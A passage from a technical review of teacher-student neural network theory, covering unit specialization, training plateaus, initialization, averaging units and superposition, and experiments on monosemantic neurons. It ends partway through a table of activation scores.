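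The second layer also makes some first-layer features stronger than others. A first-layer unit affects the output through all the second-layer units, and the sum over these paths is its effective output weight. These sums are approximately Gaussian even if the teacher's actual output weights are all equal, and the stronger features specialize earlier. In the second layer, with Gaussian output weights, the units with the largest output weights align first, starting with their connections from the strongest first-layer units.

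This ranking appears to make the first layer easier to learn. With equal output weights and about five examples per weight, HMC from a random start stalled in a state where only the first of the two hidden layers had specialized. In a network with one hidden layer and equal output weights, HMC stalled before any units had specialized. ADAM did not benefit from the extra layer and stayed near the universal solution, for reasons the paper leaves open.

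For three or more hidden layers, the paper covers only activation functions with no linear or quadratic part, such as tanh(2x) with its linear part removed. All the layers then specialize at the same amount of data, because without the lower-degree parts no signal reaches the output unless every layer is aligned. After the transition, the overlaps are largest in the first layer and decrease towards the output. Deeper teachers also require more data per layer. Standard activation functions have a linear part, so the layers of ordinary deep networks may well specialize one after another, as in the two-layer case.

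## Training dynamics and the role of initialization

Equilibrium calculations don't describe how a student reaches its final state or how long that takes. Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, worked out the path for a student that learns by gradient descent and uses each example only once.

### Equations for the overlaps

Both of Saad and Solla's networks have error-function units and output their plain sum, so errors are K times as large as with the factor 1/√K. The student's weight vectors can change length. For each new example, student unit k receives the error signal

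δₖ = g′(xₖ) · (τ − σ),

which is the student's shortfall multiplied by the slope of the unit's activation function. Gradient descent with learning rate η then adds (η/√N) · δₖ · ξ to the unit's weight vector.

The effect on the overlap Rₖₘ is the dot product of this added vector with the teacher vector bₘ, divided by N, which comes to (η/N) · δₖyₘ. One example therefore hardly changes the overlap. N examples change it by a finite amount, and over that many examples the random variation averages out. If t is the number of examples seen so far divided by N, the overlaps follow

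- dRₖₘ/dt = η⟨δₖyₘ⟩,
- dQⱼₖ/dt = η⟨δⱼxₖ⟩ + η⟨δₖxⱼ⟩ + η²⟨δⱼδₖ⟩.

The angle brackets denote averages over all possible inputs. Like the generalization error, these averages depend only on the overlaps, so the equations require no other information about the weights. With three units in each network, there are 15 equations, whatever the input dimension.

Saad and Solla derived their equations heuristically. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved that the true overlaps stay within order 1/√N of the equations' solution over any fixed range of t. The proof requires a smooth, bounded activation function, so it covers the error function but not ReLU. In their simulations with 784 inputs, a single training run followed the equations closely.

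### Approach, plateau and escape

In Saad and Solla's main example, the student and teacher each have three units, and the learning rate is 0.1. The student first matches the sum of the teacher's vectors, and with it the linear part of the teacher's output. According to the equations, this stage has a time constant of roughly 6 examples per input dimension.

The student then reaches a plateau on which its units are interchangeable. If the learning rate is small, all the student vectors become the same multiple of the sum of the teacher's vectors. Each unit is an even mixture of the features, with every feature accounting for a third of the unit's squared length. Online training with a small learning rate thus removes the large unrelated part that fixed-length student vectors keep in equilibrium.

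This also lowers the plateau. For wide networks, the error per hidden unit is 1/6 − 1/(2π), or about 0.0075, half the equilibrium figure for fixed-length vectors. The student's vectors on the plateau are so short that its units are almost linear, and only the teacher's nonlinear part contributes to the error. A larger learning rate leaves some of the unrelated part in the student's vectors and raises the plateau. In the three-unit example, an extra 0.01 in each vector's squared length raises the error from 0.020 to about 0.028.

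Specialization begins when each student unit's overlap with one teacher unit grows and its overlaps with the others shrink by the same total amount. To first order, this leaves the error unchanged, so the units have begun to separate before the loss curve shows anything. The difference grows exponentially with a time constant of

(π/2K) · √(2K − 1) · (2K + 1)^(3/2) / η,

which is about 217 examples per input dimension in the example, some 35 times longer than the time constant of the approach. Eventually the error starts to drop, and the student converges on the teacher provided that the learning rate is not too high.

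If some teacher units matter more than others, the student leaves the symmetric state in several steps, specializing to the most important units first. According to equilibrium theory, wide networks also specialize in this order as the amount of data increases.

ReLU networks can have a similar plateau. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies two student units trained to match two teacher units, using the exact average error. From small initial weights, the student first learns the direction halfway between the two teacher vectors, and its units separate only later. The halfway solution is a saddle point, meaning the error falls in at least one direction away from it. A symmetric student in this setting improves slowly but is not permanently trapped. The paper also finds no false minima in which both student units are active.

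### Why the starting point sets the wait

In a wide network close to the plateau, Saad and Solla's equations imply that each overlap tends to grow at a rate of about 0.11η times its own square. Keeping the linear part correct holds each feature's total overlap with the student units fixed, so a unit that starts with slightly more overlap with a feature gains overlap while the other units lose it. If all the units had exactly equal overlap with each feature, none would ever specialize.

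With N inputs, random initial weights produce differences of order 1/√N. These differences grow exponentially, so the time they take to become large is proportional to log N. In the three-unit example, a hundredfold increase in the number of inputs adds about 2.3 time constants, or 500 examples per input dimension. Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, likewise found a slightly longer plateau with 10⁷ inputs than with 10⁵. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) finds the same logarithmic delay in convolutional students that must converge to one of several equivalent solutions.

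Saad and Solla started their overlaps at values no larger than 10⁻¹², which would arise by chance only with around 10²⁴ input dimensions. Differences between overlaps that small take about 25 time constants, or 5,500 examples per input dimension, to grow to 0.1. The differences typical of 1,000 input dimensions take little more than one time constant. The long plateau in their example is therefore partly due to an unusually symmetric start.

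The number of units matters more than the number of inputs. For large K, the time constant approaches 2πK/η. The highest learning rate that still allows perfect learning is about √3π/K, which gives a time constant of roughly 1.15K examples per weight. The formula assumes a small learning rate, so it is only a rough guide at that rate, but the growth with K matches the result for approximate message passing. The missing quadratic part of the activation function causes this growth in both cases.

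### Students with more units than the teacher

Goldt and colleagues found that when a student has more hidden units than its teacher (K > M), what happens to the extra units depends on which of the student's weights are trained.

If only the first layer is trainable and the output weights are all 1, M of the error-function units each align with one teacher unit. The other L = K − M units have nothing to match, and with noiseless labels they would ideally switch off. With noise of variance s² in the labels, they pick up random fluctuations instead, and for small learning rates the final error is

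ε_g = (ηs²/2π) · (L + M/√3).

Each surplus unit adds about 1.7 times as much error as a useful one. A student with five units learning from a teacher with two ends up with 3.6 times the error of a two-unit student. Weight decay did not help in any of the experiments with surplus units. Even without noise, surplus units slow down the final stage of learning. In *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021), the error of a student with surplus units approaches zero as a power of the training time, while the error of a student the same size as the teacher approaches zero exponentially.

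When the output weights are also trained, students with error-function activations use all their units. In one run with five student units and two teacher units, two student units aligned with one teacher unit, with overlaps of about 0.85, and three aligned with the other. The output weights in each group added up to roughly the teacher's output weight. The student thus averages several noisy estimates of each teacher unit, and when the teacher has only one unit, the final error falls as 1/K, where K is the number of student units. Large students sometimes got stuck with their units unevenly divided between the teacher units.

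Units that all represent the same single feature are redundant but not polysemantic. The number of units that respond to a feature therefore does not measure how many features each unit responds to.

In ReLU students with fixed output weights, by contrast, all the units kept some overlap with the teacher, which Goldt and colleagues took as a lack of specialization. But two ReLU units that point along the same teacher feature, each with half the teacher vector's length, reproduce that teacher unit exactly. Every unit can therefore overlap with the teacher even if each has only one feature. To tell whether a unit is mixed, one would have to compare its largest overlap with its others.

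In much wider students, training can also create structure unrelated to the teacher's features. Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, study students about as wide as their input, with a teacher that depends on only a few directions. They separate each unit's weights into a part inside the teacher's feature space and a part outside it. The outside part carries no information about the labels, but it still develops patterns common to all units, because the units respond to the same prediction error and their updates are therefore correlated.

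In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 ReLU units, the strongest such pattern had an eigenvalue of about 63, compared with an upper edge of 4 for the initial random weights. Freezing the directions of the outside part lowered the error on new inputs. A pattern shared by many units is therefore not necessarily a feature the network has learned.

### Structured inputs

Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, introduced the hidden manifold model to bring the theory closer to images and text, which do not resemble Gaussian noise with independent components. Each input starts as a list of D random numbers, its latent coordinates. A fixed matrix mixes these into N numbers, and a nonlinear function is applied to each one. The teacher computes the label from the latent coordinates, while the student receives only the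 final N numbers as input, which are correlated and need not be Gaussian.

The two networks receive different inputs, so their weight vectors cannot be compared directly. The overlap is instead the covariance between the input to a student unit and the input to a teacher unit. It therefore measures how closely the student unit's input tracks the teacher unit's, rather than the direction of the student's weights. The calculation remains possible because these hidden-unit inputs are still jointly Gaussian when N and D are large.

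With 10,000 input dimensions, 100 latent coordinates and two units in each network, all the overlaps stayed similar in size for about the first 10 examples per input dimension. Each student unit then began to follow one teacher unit. A search of a reduced version of the equations from 1,000 starting points found only two kinds of fixed point, a symmetric saddle and a specialized solution. With six student units and two teacher units, each student unit followed exactly one teacher unit, and several student units shared the same teacher unit, as with Gaussian inputs.

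This is evidence that specialization does not require independent inputs and that it can show up in what units respond to. It is weaker evidence about sparse features, because every latent coordinate is active in every example and the calculation assumes that no student unit aligns too closely with any one of the directions that generate the data. A unit that picked out a single generating feature would violate that assumption.

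The structure of the inputs also affects the length of the plateau. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2024) finds that the plateau shortens, and can disappear, as the input covariance matrix gains distinct eigenvalues. The standard model uses ordinary Gaussian noise, whose covariance matrix has only one distinct eigenvalue, so it may exaggerate how long real networks spend on a plateau.

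Goldt and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes on the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10. The larger networks first reached about the same error as a network with one hidden unit and later improved on it, as one would expect if their units began alike and then specialized. Without a teacher, however, there were no teacher-student overlaps to confirm this, and a plateau in the error can have other causes. For example, deep networks that start from very small weights can stay near zero output for a long time before they learn anything, a delay that *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) analyzes.

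### Which initial weights produce specialization

In 2019, Goldt and colleagues found that their sigmoidal students specialized and their ReLU students did not, which suggested that the activation function determines whether a student specializes. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, argue that specialization depends mainly on the initial weights. By choosing those weights carefully, they trained a ReLU student that specialized and a sigmoidal student that did not.

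Their explanation begins with a linear network that has two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit, with its incoming and outgoing weights, forms a pathway, and the two pathways compete to learn the same relationship. Let h be a pathway's output weight and w its input weight vector. The imbalance

λ = h² − |w|²

stays constant during training when the learning rate is small. On inputs with unit variance, the pathway learns at a rate governed by √(4s² + λ²), where s is the strength of the relationship still to be learned. For s = 1, a pathway with λ = 5 has a rate 2.7 times that of a balanced one. As it learns, it also reduces what remains for the other pathway. If the faster pathway finishes before the slower one gets going, only one unit ends up active.

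In nonlinear networks, Jarvis and colleagues varied three properties of the initial weights: the scale of the first layer, the overall size of the output weights and the asymmetry between them. They trained two student units on one teacher unit and measured how evenly the student units represented it at the end of training. Asymmetry between the output weights had the largest effect for both ReLU and sigmoidal units, although the two scales also had an effect. In the abstract, they attribute specialization to "high weight entropy", but in these experiments unequal output weights, which have low entropy, favor specialization.

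Two experiments test the idea in larger networks. In the first, Jarvis and colleagues trained a β-VAE, which compresses images into a small set of latent variables and reconstructs them. The images came from 3DShapes, a synthetic dataset with known factors such as shape and color. They multiplied the usual initial scale of the encoder's earlier layers by a gain between 0.3 and 3, divided the last layer's initial scale by the same gain, and ran four random seeds per setting. Smaller gains produced latent variables that corresponded better to individual factors, with little change in reconstruction error.

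The second experiment used an autoencoder with 2,048 hidden units, trained on the 16 latent variables of a network that had learned MNIST digits. Starting with larger output weights and smaller input weights made each hidden unit respond to fewer images, even without a sparsity penalty. With the usual penalty, the initial imbalance made no difference. A unit that responds to fewer images may still represent several features, so the β-VAE result is more relevant.

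The paper also shows why two networks with the same error can differ in practice. Elastic weight consolidation can protect the weights that mattered for a student's first task while the student learns a second. This worked well at penalty strengths of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ when the student had specialized, because it had a spare unit for the second task. When both units shared the first task, strong penalties prevented new learning and weak ones allowed the student to forget the first task.

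Jarvis and colleagues disagree with Goldt and colleagues partly about what counts as specialization. Jarvis and colleagues call a student specialized if it relies on few of its units. By that standard, the sigmoidal students with several units per teacher feature are poorly specialized, even though each unit represents one feature. With a single teacher unit, no student unit can mix several teacher features, so those experiments show which initial weights lead to redundancy, but not which ones lead to polysemantic units.

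Jarvis and colleagues show that the activation function alone does not determine the outcome in networks with spare units and trainable output weights. A committee machine has fixed, equal output weights, so it lacks the asymmetry they found most important. Its activation function still determines how the transition depends on the amount of data, and its initial weights determine which student unit learns which feature and how long that takes.

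### More data and longer training

The claim that specialized weights become the best available with enough data is different from the claim that a student will reach them if it trains for long enough. Online learning makes the two easy to confuse because each training step uses a new example, so t measures both the amount of data and the training time.

The plateau in Saad and Solla's equations comes entirely from the training dynamics. The equations average over all possible inputs, so the specialized state has the lowest error from the first step. Halving a small learning rate doubles the number of examples the student trains on before it specializes, but doesn't change the number needed to identify the teacher. The length of an online plateau therefore can't be used to estimate the equilibrium data threshold.

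With a fixed training set, one can vary the amount of data and the training time separately. Below the data threshold, longer training cannot reliably align the units with the teacher and may only make them memorize the sample. Above it, training may still take a long time or end in the memorization state. As Ahr and colleagues warned, the equilibrium threshold may not apply to gradient descent. If a network's units are mixed, continuing to train on the same examples can help show whether they lack data. If the units then separate, they already had enough. Units that stay mixed may need either more data or more training, because the time needed to separate can grow exponentially with network size.

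Despite its title, *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2025) deals only with the first claim. Its learning curves plot the equilibrium error of ReLU students at high temperature against the size of the data set, not training time. The analysis uses three averages over all units instead of tracking every overlap, so it can treat students with more hidden units than inputs.

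As long as the teacher has far fewer units than inputs, the student goes through the same continuous transition at αβ ≈ 2π that Oostwal and colleagues found, whether it has fewer units than the teacher, the same number or vastly more. Because α counts examples per student weight, doubling the student's width doubles the total number of examples needed at a given temperature. Extra units lower the error before the transition because the student averages over many unspecialized units. With M teacher units and K student units, the plateau error is about 0.045 · (1 + M/K), so it falls from 0.091 for a student of matching size to 0.045 for a very wide one.

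Afanah and Rosenow find no transition when the teacher's width is a sizable fraction of the number of inputs. For K = M = N, the error goes straight to a plateau of about 0.011 and stays there no matter how much data there is. They attribute this to the student vectors remaining essentially random.

This second result conflicts with the specialized states that Barbier and colleagues found in wide ReLU networks, probably because of the approximation used in the calculation. The approximation keeps only the linear and quadratic terms in the overlaps and then drops the squared overlaps between student units. For random vectors with K = M = N, the dropped terms add up to 1/(8π), or about 0.04, which is more than three times the predicted plateau. The simplified formula also gives an error of 0.011 for a student that matches the teacher perfectly, when the true error is zero. It therefore cannot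 distinguish random units from specialized ones in this case, so the absence of a transition in the calculation is not evidence that wide students fail to specialize.

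## Students with fewer units than the teacher has features

A student with as many units as its teacher can give each feature its own unit, provided it has enough data and training. A smaller student can't, so some features have to share a unit or go unrepresented. Afanah and Rosenow's high-temperature theory allows for smaller students, but it averages over all the units, so it can't show how the features are divided among them.

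### Copying and averaging

Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023), in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, looked for the best arrangement of a student's units when it has fewer than its teacher. The teacher has M orthonormal weight vectors and outputs the unweighted sum of its units. The student has K < M units and trains both its input and output weights. The inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is the squared error averaged over all possible inputs, so limited data does not affect the result.

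A student unit can copy a single teacher unit, or it can average a group of them by pointing along the sum of their weight vectors. For a student with just one unit, Şimşek and colleagues proved that averaging the whole teacher is best. This holds for the error function, tanh, ReLU and several other activation functions. With the error function, the unit's weight vector has length 1/√(2M − 1), its output weight is M, and the loss is

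L(M) = M/3 − (2/π) · M² · arcsin(1/(2M)).

Saad and Solla's student units have exactly this weight vector on their plateau, but a single unit can't improve on it by specializing.

With several error-function units, the problem splits into separate one-unit problems. Because the error function is odd, units with orthogonal weight vectors have uncorrelated outputs for Gaussian inputs. The gradient of the loss is therefore zero when each student unit copies one teacher unit or optimally averages a group of them, provided no two student units share a teacher unit. Şimşek and colleagues proved that in the best of these arrangements, K − 1 of the K student units each copy one teacher unit and the last averages all the rest.

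Suppose the teacher has 10 units and the student has 4. Three student units each copy one teacher unit exactly. The fourth averages the remaining seven teacher units, with a weight vector of length 1/√13, or about 0.28, and an output weight of 7. Its loss is L(7), or about 0.103. The table compares this with other ways to use the four units.

| Arrangement | Loss | Share of the output's variance missed |
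|---|---|---|
| Three copies and an average of seven | 0.103 | 3.1% |
| Averages of three, three, two and two | 0.128 | 3.8% |
| One average of all ten, three units unused | 0.149 | 4.5% |
| Four copies, six teacher units ignored | 2.0 | 60% |

Ignoring teacher units is by far the worst option. A student unit that averages teacher units is much better because it misses only their nonlinear parts, as the students on Saad and Solla's plateau do.

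The uneven split has a lower loss because averaging a group of m teacher units contributes approximately 0.0150m − 0.0133/m. The groups contain ten teacher units in total, so the first term has the same sum for every split. The second term reduces the loss most when as many groups as possible have only one member.

Three of the student's units are therefore perfectly monosemantic, judged by their weights. The fourth has an overlap of 0.38 with each of seven features, so each accounts for only 14% of the unit's squared weight length. In effect, the unit stays in the symmetric state for those seven features, and more data would not change that.

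### What training finds

The theorem compares only arrangements of copies and averages, so it doesn't rule out a better solution of another kind. Şimşek and colleagues therefore trained error-function students from random initial weights, following the gradient of the exact average loss, with 20 starting points for each combination of sizes. The outcome depended on the ratio K/M:

- Below about 0.46, every run reached the best arrangement of copies and one average.
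- Between about 0.46 and 0.6, some runs reached it, while in others each student unit approximately copied a different teacher unit.
- Above about 0.6, every run ended with approximate copies.

The approximate copies have the lower loss only when K/M is above about 0.75. Between 0.6 and 0.75, training therefore consistently misses a known solution with lower loss. These boundaries come from students with 8, 12 and 16 units, so they may not apply exactly to a student with four. In a run with four student units and eight teacher units, the student reached three copies and one average. Şimşek and colleagues conjecture that this kind of arrangement has the lowest possible loss when the student is small enough compared with the teacher.

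The students went through a plateau much like Saad and Solla's. With 64 teacher units, all the student units first moved towards the average of all the teacher units. All but one then aligned with individual teacher units. The remaining unit developed negative overlaps with the features the others were copying, and these overlaps later faded to zero.

ReLU students reached similar but less tidy solutions. The outputs of orthogonal ReLU units are correlated, so the problem doesn't split into independent parts. With four student units, the best runs approximately copied teacher units when the teacher had 5, and came close to three copies and one average when it had 8 or 16. With 12 student units, an averaging unit appeared when the teacher had 32 units but not when it had 16 or 24. Some ReLU runs failed to converge, and these results describe the lowest-loss solutions among the runs that converged.

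### Why an averaging unit is not superposition

The averaging unit is polysemantic, but it differs from the polysemantic neurons that superposition is supposed to explain. Like a unit in the symmetric state, it carries only the sum of its features, not their separate values. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) consider features to be in superposition only if their directions overlap and a decoder can still recover each one to a stated accuracy. The seven features fail the second condition.

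In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the features remain recoverable. The network compresses features into fewer hidden dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them all through a ReLU at the output. In one example, it has two hidden dimensions for five features of varying importance. If the features are dense, the two most important get directions at right angles and the other three get none. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network represents the top four as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five as a pentagon.

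For example, when two features have opposite directions, one makes the hidden value positive and the other makes it negative, so two output ReLUs can each pick out one of them. The network makes a substantial error only when both features are present. Shi and colleagues note that a ReLU decoder recovers close to 100% of the two features' variance as the features become rarer. A linear decoder can recover at most half.

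The toy model differs from a committee machine in two ways. Its features are often absent, whereas a committee's Gaussian features are present in every input. It also has to reconstruct each feature separately, whereas a committee predicts a single number, which an average can approximate well.

### Why Gaussian inputs give no reason to share

The quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues helps to separate these two differences. Like a committee machine, it predicts a single sum, but its features can be sparse. The target is Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the student has fewer squared units than there are features. If Wᵢ lists the weights from feature i to the hidden units, the average loss is

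(κ − 1) · Σᵢ (|Wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 · Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

The first sum measures errors in the effects of individual features. The second measures false interactions, where the student's output depends on the product of two features although the target does not. When features share units, the first sum can shrink, but the second grows.

The balance depends on the kurtosis κ, the average fourth power of a feature scaled to have variance 1. If a feature is present with probability p, its kurtosis is proportional to 1/p. False interactions between rare features therefore add relatively less to the loss, because two rare features seldom occur together.

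For Gaussian features, κ is 3, so both sums have a coefficient of 2 and the benefit of sharing exactly cancels its harm. The next table applies the formula to 10 equally important features and 4 units. The student either uses all its capacity on four features and ignores the other six, or divides it equally among all ten.

| Features | Kurtosis | Variance missed, four features only | Variance missed, all ten share |
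|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, always present | 1.8 | 60% | 79% |
| Gaussian, always present | 3 | 60% | 60% |
| Uniform, present 10% of the time | 18 | 60% | 15% |
| Uniform, present 1% of the time | 180 | 60% | 1.6% |

If the features differ in importance, the most important ones get a full dimension each and the least important get none. Only those in between share dimensions, and their importances can differ by at most a factor of (κ − 1)/2. This factor is 8.5 for uniform features that are present 10% of the time. For Gaussian features it is 1, so there is no range of importance in which sharing is best.

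Gaussian features also remove the incentive when the network has to restore each feature separately. The best decoder for Gaussian features is linear, so a network with K hidden dimensions can recover no more variance in total than K features contain. Overlapping directions can spread this variance over more features but can't increase the total.

When Scherlis and colleagues replaced the squared activations with ReLU or GELU, they again found that features shared capacity only when they were sparse enough. Sparsity therefore matters even for a network that predicts a single sum. The task also affects how features share capacity. In Elhage and colleagues' model, many features have a capacity close to one half, as they would in opposite pairs, so a suitable rotation could limit each neuron to two of them. In the quadratic model, the shared features spread over many neurons under any rotation.

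The averaging unit shows that a small committee can contain polysemantic units even when the inputs are Gaussian. It can replace seven teacher units because one unit can reproduce the sum of their linear parts. Squared units have no linear part, so a unit in the quadratic model cannot replace several others this way. But polysemantic units in a small committee are not a good model of neurons that mix rare features.

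### Statistical mechanics with sparse features

*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) contains the closest calculation with sparse features and too few dimensions. It studies Elhage and colleagues' model with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of which are present in a typical input. In a narrow network, the features split into a group with weight vectors of substantial length and a group with weight vectors near zero, even though all the features have identical statistics. As the network gets wider, the share of represented features rises continuously until it reaches 100% at a critical width.

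The transition reflects a tradeoff between two errors. Leaving a feature out adds an error that doesn't depend on the width. Representing it causes interference with other features, which falls as the width grows. If E of the n features are present on average, the two errors become comparable at a width of order E · ln(n/E). In the example, this width is about 265, up to a constant factor that depends on how much the features vary when present. If some features occur more often than others, the network represents the frequent ones first.

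Guo and colleagues derive these results by treating the interference as Gaussian noise, and their predictions agree well with trained networks. The network represents more features than it has dimensions both above and below the critical width, so this width doesn't mark the start of superposition.

This transition is not a sparse version of the specialization transition. Guo and colleagues vary the width and do not consider finite training sets, so there is no threshold in α. The hidden layer also has no activation function, so rotating it leaves the output unchanged. The calculation therefore shows which features the network represents, but not whether any unit is monosemantic.

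No published calculation appears to treat a committee machine with sparse features and too few hidden units. The features themselves would have to be sparse, because a teacher unit that adds up many sparse input components still receives a Gaussian input. With sparse features, the standard formulas for the error would no longer apply. Ashour's conference talk *The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity* describes using statistical mechanics to study polysemantic neurons in toy models, but the abstract gives no specific results.

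### Training through a fixed bottleneck

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies sparse features and a known teacher, with a student that has fewer dimensions than there are features. The 1,024 features occur with frequencies proportional to i⁻ᵃ, where i is a feature's rank. The teacher multiplies feature i by i⁻ᵇ and outputs all 1,024 results separately, so it is not a committee machine. The student compresses the features with a fixed random matrix, applies a trainable matrix, expands the result, and then applies a bias and a ReLU.

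Without the bottleneck, the student learns features in order of frequency, and its loss falls as t^(−(a + 2b − 1)/a), where t is training time. A student with the bottleneck makes progress on all the features at once, and for much of training its loss falls approximately as 1/t, whatever the values of a and b. When a = 1.1 and b = 0, the loss without the bottleneck falls only as about t^(−0.09). The bottleneck's advantage is temporary, because a student with too few dimensions eventually reaches a loss it cannot reduce further.

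Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the random matrix, which mixes common and rare features so that they improve at similar rates. They do not derive the exponent of 1, and their linear analysis of the compressed student does not account for it. The two students also differ in more than width, since the one without a bottleneck has no ReLU or bias. The exponent appears only when the ReLU and bias are both present, so they may contribute to the speed-up.

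In the wide networks that Barbier and colleagues studied, stronger features get their own units first. Chen and colleagues' result suggests that this order depends on the student being able to separate the features. But their experiment doesn't show when mixing would develop by itself, because the random matrix imposes it from the start.

### Units that mix features by chance

Units can also be polysemantic when a network has at least as many of them as features. Lecomte and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Incidental polysemanticity*, using a network otherwise like Elhage and colleagues'. They added a penalty on the sum of the absolute hidden activations, which pushes the network to represent each feature with as few units as possible. Each training input contained exactly one feature.

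Under the penalty, a feature's larger weights grow while its smaller ones shrink to zero, so the feature usually ends up on the unit where its initial weight was largest. With m hidden units, two given features have their largest initial weights on the same unit with probability 1/m. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them leaves the unit. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU can separate the features, so both can stay.

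Half of the shared favorites have opposite signs. With n features and m units, there are about n²/2 pairs of features, which gives roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic units. For 256 features, that is 64 polysemantic units in a network of 256 units and 4 in a network of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths agreed with the prediction. A network would need about as many units as the square of the number of features to make such collisions unlikely. Adding units fixes a shortage of units much sooner, because the shortage ends once there is one unit for each feature.

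The result probably depends on features never occurring together. A commenter on the post predicted that polysemantic units would become much rarer, and might disappear, if features occurred independently. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption of no co-occurrence mattered, but considered it fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely coincide. A committee machine's features always occur together, so a unit that represents two of them can't avoid interference by having only one present at a time. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a paper on the same idea, reports that noise in the neurons can also produce polysemantic units by chance.

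The initial weights in Saad and Solla's committee affect only which unit aligns with which feature, whereas in Lecomte and colleagues' network they can affect whether a feature has a unit to itself.

Lecomte and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that one might repair a polysemantic unit by duplicating it, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and resuming training. If the unit mixed features by chance, the copies might separate, each keeping one of the features.

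## Experiments that measure monosemanticity directly

The committee-machine results describe the direction of a unit's weight vector but not which inputs activate the unit. Abedsoltan and colleagues measured both in ordinary two-layer networks, using synthetic data with known features. The networks had 4,096 hidden units with trainable biases and output weights, and neither the architecture nor the labels identified the clusters in the data.

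### Clustered data with known features

The first experiment has J = 25 equally common clusters (the paper's K) and 60 input coordinates. The first 25 coordinates reveal the cluster. For cluster i, coordinate i averages 1 and the other 24 average 0, all with a standard deviation of 0.125, so the clusters hardly overlap. The next 25 are standard Gaussian noise, and the target depends on just one of them, a different one for each cluster:

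y = gᵢ(vᵢ·x) + noise.

Here vᵢ is the cluster's predictive direction, and gᵢ is a quadratic, a cubic, a sine or a hyperbolic tangent. The last ten coordinates have no effect on the target. A network therefore has to learn 25 directions and the cluster in which each one matters.

A neuron with weight vector w is specialized if its weight score, √[(w·μᵢ)² + (w·vᵢ)²] / |w|, is at least 0.9 for some cluster i with mean μᵢ. It is also monosemantic if its activation score for that cluster, ⟨h²⟩ᵢ / Σᵣ ⟨h²⟩ᵣ, exceeds 0.5, where ⟨h²⟩ᵣ is its mean squared activation on cluster r.

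Abedsoltan and colleagues scored only "active" neurons. To select these, they multiplied the length of each neuron's weight vector by the size of its output weight, then kept the smallest set of neurons that made up 99.9% of the sum of these products. Each network trained on 500,000 examples, or about two per first-layer weight in the ReLU and GELU networks.

### What the trained neurons look like

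The table includes two gated activations, ReGLU and SwiGLU. A gated unit has two weight vectors, one for a gate that passes through a nonlinear function and one for a linear value, and it multiplies the two results. It counts as specialized only if both vectors reach 0.9 for the same cluster. The last column is the mean squared error on new inputs.

| Clusters and activation | Active neurons | Specialized, share of active | Monosemantic, share of specialized | Test error |
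|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 0.054 |
| 25, GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 0.023 |
| 25, ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | 0.012 |
| 25, SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | 0.005 |
| 50, ReLU | 3,332 | 22% | 99.5% | 0.030 |
| 50, GELU | 502 | 75% | 65% | 0.027 |
| 50, ReGLU | 399 | 75% | 99% | 0.011 |
| 50, SwiGLU | 692 | 40% | 69% | 0.004 |

The alignment is not due to chance. When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomly rotated the weights, keeping the total weight on each group of coordinates fixed, almost no neuron reached an alignment of 0.9 in 5,000 repetitions per network.

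With 25 clusters, only about a tenth of the active ReLU neurons were both specialized and monosemantic, but that is still about 400 neurons, or 16 per cluster, more than in any of the other networks. Some of the unspecialized ReLU neurons may be fitting the training sample, since the network's training error was 0.004, far below its test error, but nobody has tested this. The paper gives activation scores only for specialized neurons, so some unspecialized neurons could fire selectively without having aligned weights.

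The experiment with 50 clusters uses 20 coordinates for the cluster means and 20 for the predictive directions. Fifty directions cannot all be at right angles to one another in 20 dimensions, yet nearly all the specialized ReLU neurons were monosemantic. Overlapping features therefore need not produce polysemantic neurons, at least when there are about 80 neurons for every cluster. The rise in the monosemantic share from 66% to 99.5% is harder to explain, because the second experiment also had fewer inputs, no irrelevant coordinates, less noise around the cluster means and a different learning rate.

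In a third experiment, where the target depended on three directions per cluster, 24% of the active ReLU neurons were specialized, and 99.8% of those were monosemantic. In all three experiments, specialized neurons were more often monosemantic with ReLU than with GELU, and with ReGLU than with SwiGLU. This may be because ReLU switches off completely, while the smooth functions let a little signal through.

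Accuracy is a poor guide to monosemanticity here. SwiGLU had the lowest test error in both experiments in the table, but its specialized neurons were monosemantic less often than ReGLU's.

A layer as a whole can separate the clusters without its individual neurons being selective. In another experiment, Abedsoltan and colleagues grouped inputs by how much each neuron contributed to the output and fitted a separate predictor to each group. Their performance was close to that of predictors fitted in the same way to the true clusters.

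### Why aligned neurons fire on other clusters

A neuron that points along its cluster's predictive direction fires equally on every cluster. Adding weight along the cluster's mean makes the neuron more selective, because this raises its average input on that cluster alone.

For the 25-cluster data, the activation scores below follow from the mean square of a ReLU with Gaussian input. Every neuron in the table has a unit weight vector in the plane of one cluster's two directions, so its weight score is the maximum, 1.

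| Weight along the mean | Weight along the predictive direction | Bias | Activation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4% |
| 0.46 | 0.89 | 0 | 8% |
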